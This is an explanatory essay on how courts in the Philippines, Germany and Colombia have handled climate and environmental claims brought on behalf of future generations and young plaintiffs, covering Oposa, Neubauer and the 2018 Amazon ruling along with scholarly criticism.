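# Courts as representatives of future generations in climate and rights cases

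## Who may sue for people not yet born: the Philippine case of 1993

Future generations, meaning people not yet born, cannot vote, lobby or sue. Since the early 1990s, lawyers in several countries have asked judges to protect them, mostly in cases about forests and the climate. The case for going to court starts from a weakness in elected government. Politicians face the voters every few years, so they gain little from a policy that imposes burdens now and brings benefits in fifty years, and the people who would benefit most cannot reward them. Judges in many countries do not depend on the next election. Many also have the power of judicial review, which lets them set aside laws and government acts that conflict with a constitution or other higher law.

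Courts generally act only when someone brings a claim, and a claim must meet three requirements. The person bringing it must have standing, which is the legal entitlement to bring that particular claim. She must identify a legal right that the government has breached or is about to breach. The court must also be able to grant a remedy, which is whatever it orders or declares when a claim succeeds. These requirements are all difficult to apply when the victims do not exist yet.

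Four cases have shaped the debate. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue on behalf of themselves and future generations over logging. In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found part of the national climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030. In 2018, after 25 young people sued, Colombia's Supreme Court ordered the government to draw up plans against deforestation in the Amazon. In *Juliana v. United States* (2015 to 2025), 21 young Americans sued to make the federal government plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions, but the case ended without a trial.

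A lawsuit can represent future interests in two ways. A plaintiff can sue on behalf of people not yet born, much as a guardian sues for someone who cannot speak. A young plaintiff can also sue over her own later life. A girl who was ten in 2020 will be forty in 2050, and has a personal interest in the climate of that year. Children alive today are a different group from future generations, though courts often treat the two together. Bertram (2022), in *‘For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow’*, compared ten climate lawsuits that rely on intergenerational equity, the principle that each generation owes fair treatment to those after it. He found that the principle had spread through international and constitutional law for five decades but had stayed mostly at the margins of legal practice. The Philippine case is the early exception, and the children in it sued both for themselves and for people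 not yet born.

### The children's complaint

Antonio Oposa Jr., an environmental lawyer, filed the suit in 1990 in the Regional Trial Court of Makati, in Metro Manila. His clients were children from around the country, including his own, who sued through their parents. They claimed to represent their own generation and "generations yet unborn". The defendant was Fulgencio Factoran Jr., then Secretary of Environment and Natural Resources, whose department issued timber licence agreements, the permits under which companies logged public forest. The children wanted the court to order him to cancel every such licence in the country and to stop renewing licences or processing applications for new ones.

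According to the children's complaint, 54 per cent of the Philippines' roughly 30 million hectares of land ought to be forest. They said that rainforest had covered some 16 million hectares, or 53 per cent, twenty-five years earlier. Satellite images from 1987 showed about 1.2 million hectares left. More recent surveys had found only 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest, 2.8 per cent of the land, and some 3 million hectares of immature secondary growth. Logging licences covered 3.89 million hectares, slightly more than the old-growth and secondary forest combined.

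The children said the country was losing 200,000 hectares of forest a year, or about 25 hectares an hour, and predicted that none would be left by about the end of the decade. At that rate, the 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest would last a little over four years and the full 3.85 million hectares about nineteen, so the prediction fits the old-growth forest better than the total. The children listed consequences including erosion, drying rivers, floods, the loss of species and a reduced capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, which they linked to global warming.

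Factoran asked the trial court to dismiss the suit. He argued that the children had no cause of action, meaning they had not identified a legal right of theirs that he had violated, and that logging policy was a political question for the legislature and the executive. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the suit on 18 July 1991, adding that cancelling the licences would impair contracts, which the constitution forbids. Oposa took the dismissal to the Supreme Court.

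### The Supreme Court's reasoning

On 30 July 1993 the Supreme Court reversed the trial judge, in an opinion by Justice Hilario Davide Jr. The case had ended before either side offered evidence, so the Court assumed that the children's allegations, including their forest figures, were true and asked whether they amounted to a valid claim. It did not rule on whether the figures were accurate.

The Court dealt with standing first. It accepted the case as a class suit, in which a few people sue for a group too large to bring to court, because the state of the forests concerned every citizen. It also held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. Suing for future generations was new. Under Article 40 of the Philippine Civil Code, legal personality begins at birth, with an exception for a child already conceived, so people not yet conceived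 cannot ordinarily be parties to a lawsuit.

The Court allowed the suit under a doctrine it called intergenerational responsibility, which holds that each generation must preserve nature for the next and may sue to do so. ESCR-Net's *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al* quotes the Court as saying that children who assert their own right to a sound environment also carry out "their obligation to ensure the protection of that right" for later generations. Because this reasoning derives the authority to sue from a duty of the living, the Court did not have to decide whether someone who does not yet exist can hold a right today.

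The Court next considered the right itself. Article II, section 16 of the 1987 constitution commits the state to protect "the right of the people to a balanced and healthful ecology". The clause is outside the Bill of Rights, in the Declaration of Principles and State Policies, which lawyers commonly read as guidance to Congress. The Court held that section 16 was self-executing, so a citizen could rely on it without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Philippine Collegian's *Law as a creative tool against environmental degradation* describes this answer as novel. Davide wrote that the right concerned self-preservation and would exist even if nobody had written it down. The right also carried a duty not to impair the environment. A 1987 executive order and the Administrative Code of the same year had made Factoran's department responsible for managing the forests, expressly taking later generations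 into account. If the department had licensed the destruction of nearly all the forests, as the children alleged, it had breached that duty.

The political-question defence failed because Article VIII, section 1 of the same constitution gives courts a duty to determine whether any branch of government has committed a "grave abuse of discretion". The drafters added this duty after the rule of Ferdinand Marcos, during which courts had often declined to examine the executive's actions. The Court reasoned that it could no longer refuse a case merely because it challenged a policy decision.

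The Court relied on older rulings that a timber licence is a privilege, not a contract. The state can withdraw it when the public interest requires, and the forestry code expressly gave the President that power. The Court added that even if the licences had been contracts, the government could still regulate them to protect health and welfare. Nobody has a contractual right to renew an expired licence.

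Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed that the suit should go ahead, but his separate opinion anticipated much of the later criticism. He observed that the class seemed to include everyone living in the country "whether now or in the future", so apparently anyone who stood to benefit from environmental protection could sue for it. His main worry was that the right was too general. He found it hard to imagine a broader phrase than "a balanced and healthful ecology", and he wanted the children to identify something narrower, such as a specific duty in an environmental statute. Defendants need to know which rule they have supposedly broken in order to defend themselves. Without such a rule, a court has only the "grave abuse" standard to apply, and Feliciano feared that judges would end up making social and economic policy for which they have no special competence.

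### What happened to the case

The judgment revived the suit, sent it back to the trial court and allowed the children to add the licence holders as defendants, since those companies had a right to be heard before their licences were cancelled. It did not cancel any licences itself. The plaintiffs would have had to prove their case against each logging company in turn, but they did not pursue it, and no trial took place. The number of timber licences fell steeply over the following years as the department withdrew some, let others expire and closed old-growth forest to logging. That policy had begun before July 1993 and did not result from any order in this case.

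The ruling had more influence abroad than in the Philippines. Environmental lawyers in other countries cited it, and Oposa became well known among them, but he conceded that the Philippine legal profession hardly knew the case. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice recognised intergenerational equity and told states to have due regard for later generations, but it did not say who may bring a claim in a national court. Daily Guardian's *The climate opinion that validates us* overstates the resemblance when it presents the opinion as an almost verbatim echo of *Oposa*.

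Section 16 has had more effect inside the Philippines than the children's standing has. In 2008 the Supreme Court ordered a group of government agencies to clean up Manila Bay and kept the case open to supervise them. The judges cited an obligation to future generations, but the plaintiffs were ordinary residents who could sue without representing people not yet born. The Court was still supervising the clean-up twelve years later, when Leonen (2020), in *Metropolitan Manila Development Authority v. Concerned Residents of Manila Bay*, urged his colleagues to close the case and hand the work to the executive.

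### Gatmaytan's criticism and the rules of 2010

The most persistent critic of *Oposa* is Dante Gatmaytan, a Philippine professor of constitutional law. In *The end of cute*, Gatmaytan (2015) restated his position of more than a decade that the Court would have decided the case the same way if the children had invoked only their own right to a healthful ecology. In his view, the passage about the unborn was never binding doctrine. This view has some merit because the government had not disputed that the children could bring a class suit, and the Court ruled on the point on its own initiative.

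In 2010 the Supreme Court made that passage a written rule in its Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases. Section 5 allows any Filipino citizen to file an action to enforce environmental laws "in representation of others, including minors or generations yet unborn". The court must then issue an order describing the claim and inviting interested parties to say within fifteen days whether they wish to intervene. The plaintiff may publish the order in a newspaper or send copies to the affected barangays, the smallest units of local government.

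Gatmaytan took the rule as proof of his point, though it could also be read as a victory for *Oposa*. Any citizen can now sue without showing a personal injury, so he saw no added benefit in naming the unborn as clients. He found further support in an April 2015 decision about oil exploration in the Tañon Strait, a protected seascape. Two women had filed one of the petitions in the name of the whales and dolphins living there. The Court saw no need to decide whether animals have standing, because the 2010 rules already allowed the women to sue as stewards of nature. Gatmaytan concluded that the other beneficiaries are irrelevant when there is a human petitioner.

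Defenders of *Oposa* reply that a ruling's value goes beyond what the winners gain, because it settles what an unclear law means and later litigants can build on it. This fairly describes what happened to section 16, but the argument is a weaker defense of the passage on standing, which Gatmaytan criticizes.

He does allow that invoking the unborn would matter if the plaintiffs asked for something more on their account, such as stricter protection because the damage lasts for centuries, but he notes that nobody argued this in *Oposa*. The exception may be wider than he suggests. Suppose a mine will poison groundwater that reaches the nearest wells in 150 years. No one alive has been injured, so if plaintiffs could assert only their own rights, no one could sue over that harm. Section 5 would let someone do so. But logging in 1990 and oil drilling in the Tañon Strait threatened living people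 as well, so those cases never used the rule that way.

### Leonen's objection

Gatmaytan thinks that suing on behalf of the unborn is useless, while Marvic Leonen, a Supreme Court justice who had practised environmental law, thinks it can hurt them. In *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*, Leonen (2015) collected the objections he had raised in two earlier cases, *Arigo v. Swift* and *Paje v. Casiño*.

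Leonen's main legal argument relies on res judicata, the rule that a final judgment binds the parties and prevents them from litigating the same matter again. In a representative suit, the people represented count as the real parties. Leonen reasoned that if a volunteer sues for future generations and loses, the judgment binds those generations, who had no part in choosing the volunteer, the evidence or the arguments. His example was *Paje*, a challenge to a power plant in which, he wrote, the petitioners' technical evidence was so poor that they had put at risk the remedies of everyone they claimed to represent, including the unborn.

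He also doubted that anyone can know what later people will want. They will live in other circumstances and may disagree among themselves, and a judgment now "reduces the autonomy of our children". He would have preferred to abandon *Oposa* altogether. Failing that, he would allow suits under the doctrine only on four conditions:

- there is a clear legal basis for the representative suit;
- the concerns are actual ones that rest squarely on an existing legal right;
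- no countervailing interests can exist within the population represented or among those yet to be born;
- standing is absolutely necessary, because a catastrophe is so imminent that protection cannot wait.

The third condition would exclude nearly every suit. Some descendants of the loggers' generation would presumably have preferred the roads and schools that timber revenue might have paid for, and no plaintiff could rule that out. The fourth condition fits badly with slow damage, which is the subject of most suits for future generations.

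The argument from res judicata is stronger, though its force depends on how strictly later courts apply the rule. A judgment ordinarily settles a dispute on the facts as they stood, so a new licence, or evidence of harm that nobody could have had at the time, can support a new claim. The notice procedure in section 5 also gives better-prepared parties a chance to join, although only living people can answer a notice. If no one sues and the companies fell the forest, later generations are also bound by a result they never argued for.

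Representation can go wrong even when the clients are alive and, unlike future generations, able to disown their lawyers. In 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition over the West Philippine Sea that the national bar association had filed for fishermen from Palawan and Zambales, after some of the fishermen disowned it, PTV News reported in *Supreme Court junks petition for the Writ of Kalikasan*.

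Leonen has been less strict in practice than in theory. In the Tañon Strait case he rejected the petition for the whales, but he accepted that local fisherfolk could sue for themselves and for "the present and future generations of Filipinos" whose rights were similarly affected. The exploration had reduced their catch, which was direct damage that could also outlast them. Under that approach, a living plaintiff can sue for the unborn only if she has been injured herself, which is close to Gatmaytan's picture of the unborn as a passenger who changes nothing. Leonen set out these views in separate opinions, which do not bind later courts, and section 5 remains in force.

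### How later rulings narrow the doctrine

The Supreme Court has limited these suits mainly through its rules on particular remedies. The 2010 rules created the writ of kalikasan ("nature"), a fast procedure for large-scale environmental harm. Velasco (2017), in *G.R. No. 211010*, explained that the writ covers damage that threatens the life, health or property of people in two or more cities or provinces. The petitioners in that case included children who claimed to represent the "children of the future", and they wanted the government to give half of the country's road space to people without cars. The Court accepted that the rules had loosened standing for the writ, so that petitioners need only represent the inhabitants who suffer the damage. But it held that only someone personally aggrieved can seek continuing mandamus, an order that keeps an agency under court supervision until it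 does its duty. The petitioners lost on both remedies because they failed to show that the government had neglected a legal duty.

In a more recent case, residents of Sibuyan Island asked for the writ against a company that had explored for nickel and tried to export 50,000 wet metric tons of ore. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *G.R. No. 277730* (2025), Justice Zalameda quoted their argument that they met the two-province requirement because the damage reached the whole world, "both present and future generations", as the island's species live nowhere else. The full Court denied the petition on 4 November 2025. According to BusinessWorld's *SC junks petition vs mining on Sibuyan Island*, the judges held that the residents had not proved damage across two or more cities or provinces. Leonen (2025), in *G.R. No. 277730*, agreed with the result. The decision still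 allows people to sue on the ground of intergenerational responsibility, but the test for the writ depends on how far the damage spreads, so damage that lasts for centuries on one small island could fail it.

On 28 January 2026, the Court restated the requirements of the writ in *G.R. No. 262969* (Caguioa, 2026), its ruling on a petition against the return of mining to Manicani Island. Young plaintiffs continue to rely on section 16. Laqui (2026) reported in *Students ask Supreme Court to stop tree-cutting for Manila SALEX project* that five students asked the Court on 23 July 2026 to stop tree-cutting for a road project in Manila. The students also challenge a section of the Public-Private Partnership Code that they argue limits courts' power to protect the right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

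## Turning future burdens into a present right: the German ruling of 2021

German constitutional law has no equivalent of the suit that the Philippine children brought for generations yet unborn. Anyone who brings a constitutional complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court must argue that the state has violated their own fundamental rights and that the violation already affects them. That argument is hard to make against a policy that does most of its damage after 2030. In its order of 24 March 2021, the Court held that letting people emit too much now already affects the freedom of people alive today, because climate policy would have to restrict them drastically later. Lawyers call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants.

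### The complaints and the 2019 Act

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court decided four complaints together. The complainants all argued that Germany was cutting greenhouse gases too slowly. Eleven people in Germany and two environmental associations filed the first complaint in 2018. Ten German minors brought another, and nine people living on German islands or near the coast, most of them adolescents and young adults, brought a third. The fourth came from twelve people in Bangladesh and three in Nepal.

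The complainants mainly challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut its emissions to at least 55 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, and an annex set yearly limits for six sectors. Transport, for example, could emit the equivalent of 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 and 95 million in 2030.

The Act referred to a commitment to reach greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 but set no emission limits for the years after 2030. It instructed the government to set steadily falling limits for those years in 2025 by ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue without the full legislative procedure. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, had to consent, but the Act presumed its consent if it did not consider the ordinance within six sitting weeks.

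### What the Court rejected

The complainants relied mainly on Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects life and physical integrity. The Court agreed that this article obliges the state to protect people against climate change, but the Court gives the legislature wide discretion over how. It finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, has chosen measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or has fallen significantly short of the goal.

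Germany had crossed none of these thresholds. It had ratified the Paris Agreement, in which states agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and it had a law aimed at climate neutrality. The state could also reduce the danger to health by adapting, such as through flood protection and corridors of fresh air in hot cities. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 per cent by 2030, but the Court thought there was still time to close the gap. A claim about damage to property failed for similar reasons.

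The Court left open whether Germany owes a duty of protection to people in Bangladesh and Nepal, because it would have found no breach even if the duty existed. Complainants from those countries also could not object to future restrictions in Germany, since they would not have to live under them.

The two associations had presented themselves as "advocates of nature". The Court dismissed their complaint because German law does not provide for this kind of standing, though it acknowledged that such suits would make environmental protection more effective. Winter (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights*, found this too strict. He pointed out that German courts let companies invoke economic rights, although a company, as a legal construct, does not invent or manufacture anything itself. He saw no reason why an association could not also invoke the right to health for its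 members.

The Court stressed that the complainants were asserting their own rights, and that neither unborn people nor future generations as a whole currently have fundamental rights.

### An objective duty towards future generations

Article 20a of the Basic Law nevertheless obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "also in responsibility for the future generations" in Winter's translation. The Court described this as an objective duty, which binds the state but gives no individual a right to enforce it. It relied partly on the constitutional reforms of 1994, when the legislature considered a personal right to environmental protection, decided against it, and placed Article 20a outside the part of the constitution that lists fundamental rights. The Philippine constitution's clause on a healthful ecology is also outside its bill of rights, but the Supreme Court there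 let citizens sue on it directly.

The Court derived a second objective duty from Article 2(2), which obliges the state to protect the life and health of future generations as well as people alive today. As with the first duty, future generations cannot yet hold the corresponding right.

Article 20a is still binding law that judges can apply. The Court read it as an obligation to take climate action and ultimately to reach climate neutrality. The article does not name a temperature, but the legislature had written the Paris limits into the 2019 Act, and the Court adopted them as the constitutional standard. Parliament may change that standard only openly and must justify any weaker goal. Climate protection does not automatically override other interests, but its weight grows as warming gets worse. The government cannot excuse itself by pointing out that Germany causes only about 2 per cent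 of global emissions. International cooperation depends on trust that each country will do its part, so a state that holds back gives others a reason to do the same.

### Intertemporal freedom

Living complainants could not sue over a breach of Article 20a alone. They needed a right of their own, and the Court found it in the Basic Law's general protection of freedom. Article 2(1) protects a person's freedom to act as she likes within the limits of the law, and other articles protect specific freedoms such as the choice of occupation. Almost everything people do with these freedoms, from heating a flat to buying clothes, causes some carbon dioxide emissions.

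The Court reasoned that carbon dioxide's warming effect is practically irreversible because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long. Since the constitution limits how much warming the state may allow, it also limits how much Germany may still emit. Each tonne emitted now reduces the amount left, and as that amount shrinks, the constitution requires the state to prohibit more and more activities that cause emissions. A law that allows high emissions now therefore already determines part of the later prohibitions. The Court called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom.

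The court concluded from this that fundamental rights are intertemporal guarantees of freedom, meaning they protect a person's freedom over time, including against burdens that today's legislature pushes into the future. The complainants were already affected, because by the time the restrictions arrived it could be too late to sue over what caused them. They could sue even though almost everyone in Germany would face the same restrictions, since each of them would experience the restrictions personally.

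This reasoning also brought Article 20a back into the case. Under a doctrine from the Court's *Elfes* judgment of 1957, the state may restrict a fundamental right only through a law that complies with the whole constitution, including its objective duties. So once the complainants had shown a threat to their own freedom, the Court could check whether the Act satisfied Article 20a. Mathias Hong, a legal scholar who defends the ruling, notes in *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the doctrine partly turns Article 20a into a right people can sue on.

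The Act also had to be proportionate, so it could not divide the burden of cutting emissions too unevenly over time. One generation may not use up most of the permitted emissions while making little effort to reduce them if this leaves the next with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom.

### The carbon budget

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit if warming is to stay below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. Scientists can calculate it because warming rises roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C.

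The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the government, used these estimates to calculate a national budget. It chose a warming limit of 1.75°C, again with a 67 per cent chance of staying within it, and based Germany's share on its 1.1 per cent of the world's population. This gave Germany a budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards.

The Court compared this with the Act:

| Step in the calculation | Gigatonnes |
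|---|---|
| National carbon dioxide budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| All greenhouse gases the Act allowed from 2020 to 2030 | about 7 |
| Carbon dioxide within that amount, at 88 per cent | a good 6 |
| Carbon dioxide budget left after 2030 | less than 1 |

The Court's total of 7 gigatonnes was approximate, because the annex gave energy-sector limits for only three of the eleven years. If the energy limits fall evenly between those years, the six sectors add up to about 7.4 gigatonnes, and less than 0.2 gigatonnes of the budget remains. Neither total includes emissions from land use or international flights and shipping.

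The Act still allowed the six sectors to emit 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, of which perhaps 480 million would be carbon dioxide. On the Court's figures, the remaining budget would barely last another year. To stay within it, Germany would have to move from heavy dependence on fossil fuels to climate neutrality soon after 2030.

How much this would restrict freedom depends on what alternatives exist by then. A ban on petrol cars is a severe restriction unless the country already has clean transport. New technology and infrastructure take years to spread, so the time left for the transition matters as much as the amount of carbon dioxide.

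### How the Court handled uncertainty

All of these figures are imprecise. The IPCC put the uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions at 400 gigatonnes in either direction, almost as much as the global budget for 1.5°C. Uncertainty about past warming could change the budget by another 250 gigatonnes either way, and so could future cuts in other greenhouse gases. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by up to 100 gigatonnes. Germany's share is also open to dispute, because population is only one way to divide the total. A method that gave more weight to past emissions or wealth would leave Germany with less.

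The Court concluded that the budget estimate of 6.7 gigatonnes was too uncertain to serve as an exact legal limit. Even on that estimate, the emissions allowed by the Act would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it. The Court therefore could not find a breach of Article 20a, and it left the 55 per cent target in place. But the true budget could also be smaller than estimated, and the legislature must take account of reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm even when they fall short of proof. The risk of drastic restrictions after 2030 was large enough that parliament had to take precautions against it, and the Act did not contain enough of them.

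Winter considers the Court's treatment of the emissions budget inconsistent. The Court emphasised the budget's uncertainty and deferred to parliament when it examined health and Article 20a, but seemed to treat the same budget as settled when it examined proportionality. The best answer is that the two questions require different degrees of certainty. The Court would have needed a reliable figure that the emission limits up to 2030 exceeded to strike them down, but it needed only a serious risk that the years after 2030 would be difficult to require a plan for them. The order supports this reading, since the Court expressly said that it could not determine whether the later restrictions would become unacceptable.

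### The order

The Court unanimously declared the 2030 target and the yearly limits incompatible with fundamental rights, but only because the law lacked adequate rules for the period after 2030. The existing provisions stayed in force. Parliament had until 31 December 2022 to set out how the targets would continue from 2031.

Without prescribing any percentage, the Court required targets that were set early enough, reached far enough ahead and were detailed enough for people and companies to plan around them. If the transport sector knows years in advance that its allowance will shrink, manufacturers can develop other vehicles and workers can consider commuting costs when they choose where to live. Parliament also had to set the yearly amounts itself, or at least the criteria for them, rather than simply consent to a government ordinance, because decisions that affect freedom this much need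 a public legislative debate.

### Does the concept hold together?

Winter, one of the critics of the Court's reasoning, noted that the complainants had asked for protection of their health, jobs and property, and the Court "made them ask" for the freedom to consume energy. Only one of the four complaints had explicitly discussed future restrictions in terms of freedom. The Court relied on its power to consider every fundamental right that a case touches, whether or not the complainants invoke it. Winter added that the complainants were happy enough, since the ruling favored the faster emissions cuts they wanted.

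Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, criticised the ruling more fundamentally, arguing that the Court was wrong to give fundamental rights themselves a time dimension. In her view, rights create legal relationships between people, and between people and the state, and future interests are protected only within those relationships. The Court's approach makes it possible to avoid asking whether the state can owe legal duties to people who will hold rights later. Behrendt thinks this question must be faced and that the answer is yes. According to a Universität Mannheim summary of her work, she concludes that fundamental rights already contain duties towards the future interests of both present and future people, without any additional legal rule.

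Hong's defence of the ruling offers a partial reply. He accepts that intertemporal freedom does not fit either traditional category, the right against state interference or the state's duty to protect. It combines elements of both, because it requires parliament to act now so that the state will not have to interfere more severely later. Hong argues that this novelty is no objection if the concept is a convincing reading of the constitution, since judges have always had to apply constitutional rights to new threats.

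The Court's approach also has a practical advantage over Behrendt's because it gives the right to a living person who can bring a complaint under the existing rules. Behrendt may be correct that the state already owes duties to the unborn, but someone would still need standing to enforce them, and her criticism is less helpful on who that would be.

Another objection is that the ruling protects today's young people more than the unborn. Hong's description of the right supports this. He writes that it primarily stops older generations from burdening later generations that are "already living", and that it helps the young most because they have more years ahead of them. Someone born in 2060 will live with the climate that Germany and other countries leave behind, but if the transition succeeds, she will not experience the abrupt restrictions of the 2030s on which the complainants based their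 case.

The reply is that young people today and future generations both need earlier emissions cuts, at least for now. Such cuts ease the later burden on a person who is fifteen today and usually mean less total warming for people born after her. Because the complainants relied on their own freedom, the Court could also examine Article 20a, which exists partly for future generations. The Court said that the article concerns how burdens are divided between generations, so that later ones who want to preserve nature need not resort to "radical abstinence".

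This reply works only as long as the interests of today's young people and the unborn coincide. Spreading a fixed carbon budget more evenly over the years helps the young, but the unborn benefit mainly from a smaller budget. Intertemporal freedom governs how the burden is spread, while the size of the budget depends on Article 20a, where the Court gave parliament wide discretion and found no breach. A looser temperature limit would reduce the restrictions that today's young people face, at the expense of those born later. The constraint on that choice is the objective duty in Article 20a, so the unborn depend on the part of the ruling that the Court enforced least strictly.

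### What happened afterwards

The order came out at the end of April 2021, about five months before a federal election, and the governing parties welcomed it. Within weeks they introduced an amendment, which the Bundestag passed before the election. According to Verfassungsblog, the new Act raised the 2030 reduction target from 55 to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and made greenhouse gas neutrality by 2045 binding. Germany emitted 1,251 million tonnes in 1990, so the new 2030 target lowered permitted emissions from about 563 to 438 million tonnes. The Court had left the earlier 2030 target standing, but with the election near and climate policy high among voters' concerns, the ruling prompted lawmakers to go further than it required.

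In January 2022 the Court declined to extend its reasoning to Germany's federal states. Complainants had argued that several states had weak climate laws or none. The Court answered that no law assigned each state even a rough carbon budget. Without a limit on a state's emissions, high emissions now did not legally compel that state to restrict freedom later, so there was no advance effect.

Geiger, in *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, regards this as a contradiction. No binding rule divides the global budget among countries either, yet in 2021 the Court used a German share based on population. In 2022 it refused to divide the German budget among the states by the same method because, it said, other methods were possible. Geiger suspects a practical motive. If the states do too little, the Court can still hold the federal government responsible for the national total, but no German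 court can correct a collective failure by all countries. The distinction makes sense as a way of deciding whom to hold responsible, but the Court still treated the two budgets inconsistently.

The Court also refused a second complaint, which sought a speed limit on motorways. It said that complainants must in principle challenge the total emissions the law allows, not the absence of a single measure. Both decisions limited claims of intertemporal freedom to national climate policy as a whole.

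In 2024 parliament weakened the Climate Change Act. The targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045 remained, but a sector that exceeded its yearly limit no longer triggered an immediate programme of cuts. The government had to act only if forecasts in two consecutive years showed that total emissions up to 2030 would be too high. Environmental groups responded with new constitutional complaints. Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024) describes one that the group filed with Germanwatch and more than 54,000 co-complainants. The page's summary, updated in July 2026, mentions no decision by the Court. The complaints raise the question, unanswered in the 2021 order, of whether parliament can violate future freedom by loosening the means of reaching its targets even if it keeps the targets.

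Associations have had more success in the administrative courts, where they can sue under environmental statutes without claiming a fundamental right. In a case brought by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 29 January 2026 that the government had to add enough measures to its 2023 climate programme to reach the 2030 target. Parliament had adopted that target, a 65 per cent cut in emissions, after *Neubauer*, so the 2021 order contributed indirectly to the result. The government adopted a new programme in March 2026, but the Expert Council on Climate Issues, which reviews the government's figures under the Act, still found that Germany was missing a climate target.

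New complaints reached Karlsruhe in the autumn. Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reported on 1 October that four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe were challenging a new buildings act, which they said would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades. On 30 November, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reported another complaint, from a group including BUND, an environmental association that had taken part in the 2021 case. According to Jendrischik (2026), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*, that complaint targets the same buildings act, support for gas-fired power stations and a law on trapping carbon dioxide and storing it underground (carbon capture and storage). In its own statement, BUND argued that this technique prolongs the use of fossil fuels and that the right to freedom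 requires a rapid exit from coal, oil and gas.

These cases will test the limits the Court set in 2022. Like the 2019 Act, a law that keeps gas boilers or power stations running for decades commits the country to emissions that will leave less room for emissions later. But it is a single measure, like the missing speed limit. The complainants will probably have to show that such laws make the national total unachievable without severe restrictions later, and the government can answer that it may still make up the difference elsewhere.

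## What a court can order and whether it is obeyed: Colombia and the United States

Germany's Constitutional Court asked parliament only for a plan for the years after 2030, and parliament supplied one within months. Plaintiffs elsewhere have asked judges for much more. In 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court gave the president, two ministries, three regional agencies and dozens of municipalities deadlines for ending deforestation in the Amazon. In 2020 a United States appeals court accepted that 21 young people had enough evidence of harm from climate change to sue, but held that no order within its power could help them.

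### The Colombian tutela

In late January 2018, a group of 25 Colombians aged between 7 and 25 sued the government over the loss of the Amazon forest, with the support of Dejusticia, a human rights organisation in Bogotá. Colombia had committed to reducing net deforestation in the Amazon to zero by 2020, but the rate was rising. The plaintiffs argued that the deforestation threatened their rights to a healthy environment, life, health, food and water.

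The plaintiffs used the tutela, a court action by which anyone can seek protection of fundamental rights. The first judge must normally rule within ten days. Colombia has a separate, slower procedure, the *acción popular*, for collective rights. On 12 February a chamber of the Bogotá Superior Tribunal refused the tutela because it thought the claim was collective and belonged in that procedure.

The Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia) reversed the tribunal on 5 April 2018 in *STC4360-2018*. According to InforMEA, an online portal on environmental law, the Court applied four tests for using a tutela in a case about a collective right. The collective harm must be connected to a violation of individual rights, the plaintiff must be personally affected, the violation or threat must be real and not hypothetical, and the order must aim to restore the individual rights. The Court found that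 the plaintiffs met all four. Its finding on the fourth test is the hardest to accept, because an order that protects a forest covering about two fifths of the country benefits the whole population.

### From the forest to the plaintiffs and the unborn

Most of the plaintiffs did not live in the forest, so the Court had to explain how clearing it affected them. It reasoned that deforestation releases greenhouse gases and disturbs the water cycle that supplies other regions. Deforestation was Colombia's largest source of these gases, according to government data. The national weather and environment institute, IDEAM, projected that the country would be 2.14°C warmer within the plaintiffs' expected lifetimes. As in the German case, a young plaintiff could therefore base her claim on harm she would face later in her own life.

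In its announcement of the ruling, Corte Suprema de Justicia (2018) reported that Amazon deforestation rose 44 per cent, from 56,952 hectares in 2015 to 70,074 in 2016, but that is an increase of 23 per cent. The 44 per cent figure was for the whole country. The mistake does not affect the Court's reasoning much, because deforestation was rising on either measure while the government had promised to end it.

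The Court went further than the German judges on the unborn. It held that fundamental rights protect the person who claims them and also other people, including "the subjects not yet born", who deserve the environmental conditions that people enjoy now. It based their rights on a duty of solidarity within the human species and on the intrinsic value of nature. The living owe the unborn a duty not to destroy what they will need, which limits the freedom of people today. The Court did not explain how someone can hold a right before she exists, but it did not strictly need to, because the living plaintiffs had already met the tests for a tutela.

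The Court also declared the Colombian Amazon a subject of rights, entitled to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. Völkerrechtsblog's *Protecting Whose Children* (2022) points out that the plaintiffs had not asked for this. The judges followed a 2016 Constitutional Court ruling that had given the Atrato River the same status, and they stressed that the state had failed to stop forest clearing even inside national parks. The declaration was meant to give the forest a claim of its own, without anyone having to show that its loss had injured a particular person. The Constitutional Court had appointed guardians to speak for the Atrato, but the Supreme Court appointed none for the Amazon. The declaration therefore added little to the orders, which the plaintiffs had won on the basis of their own rights.

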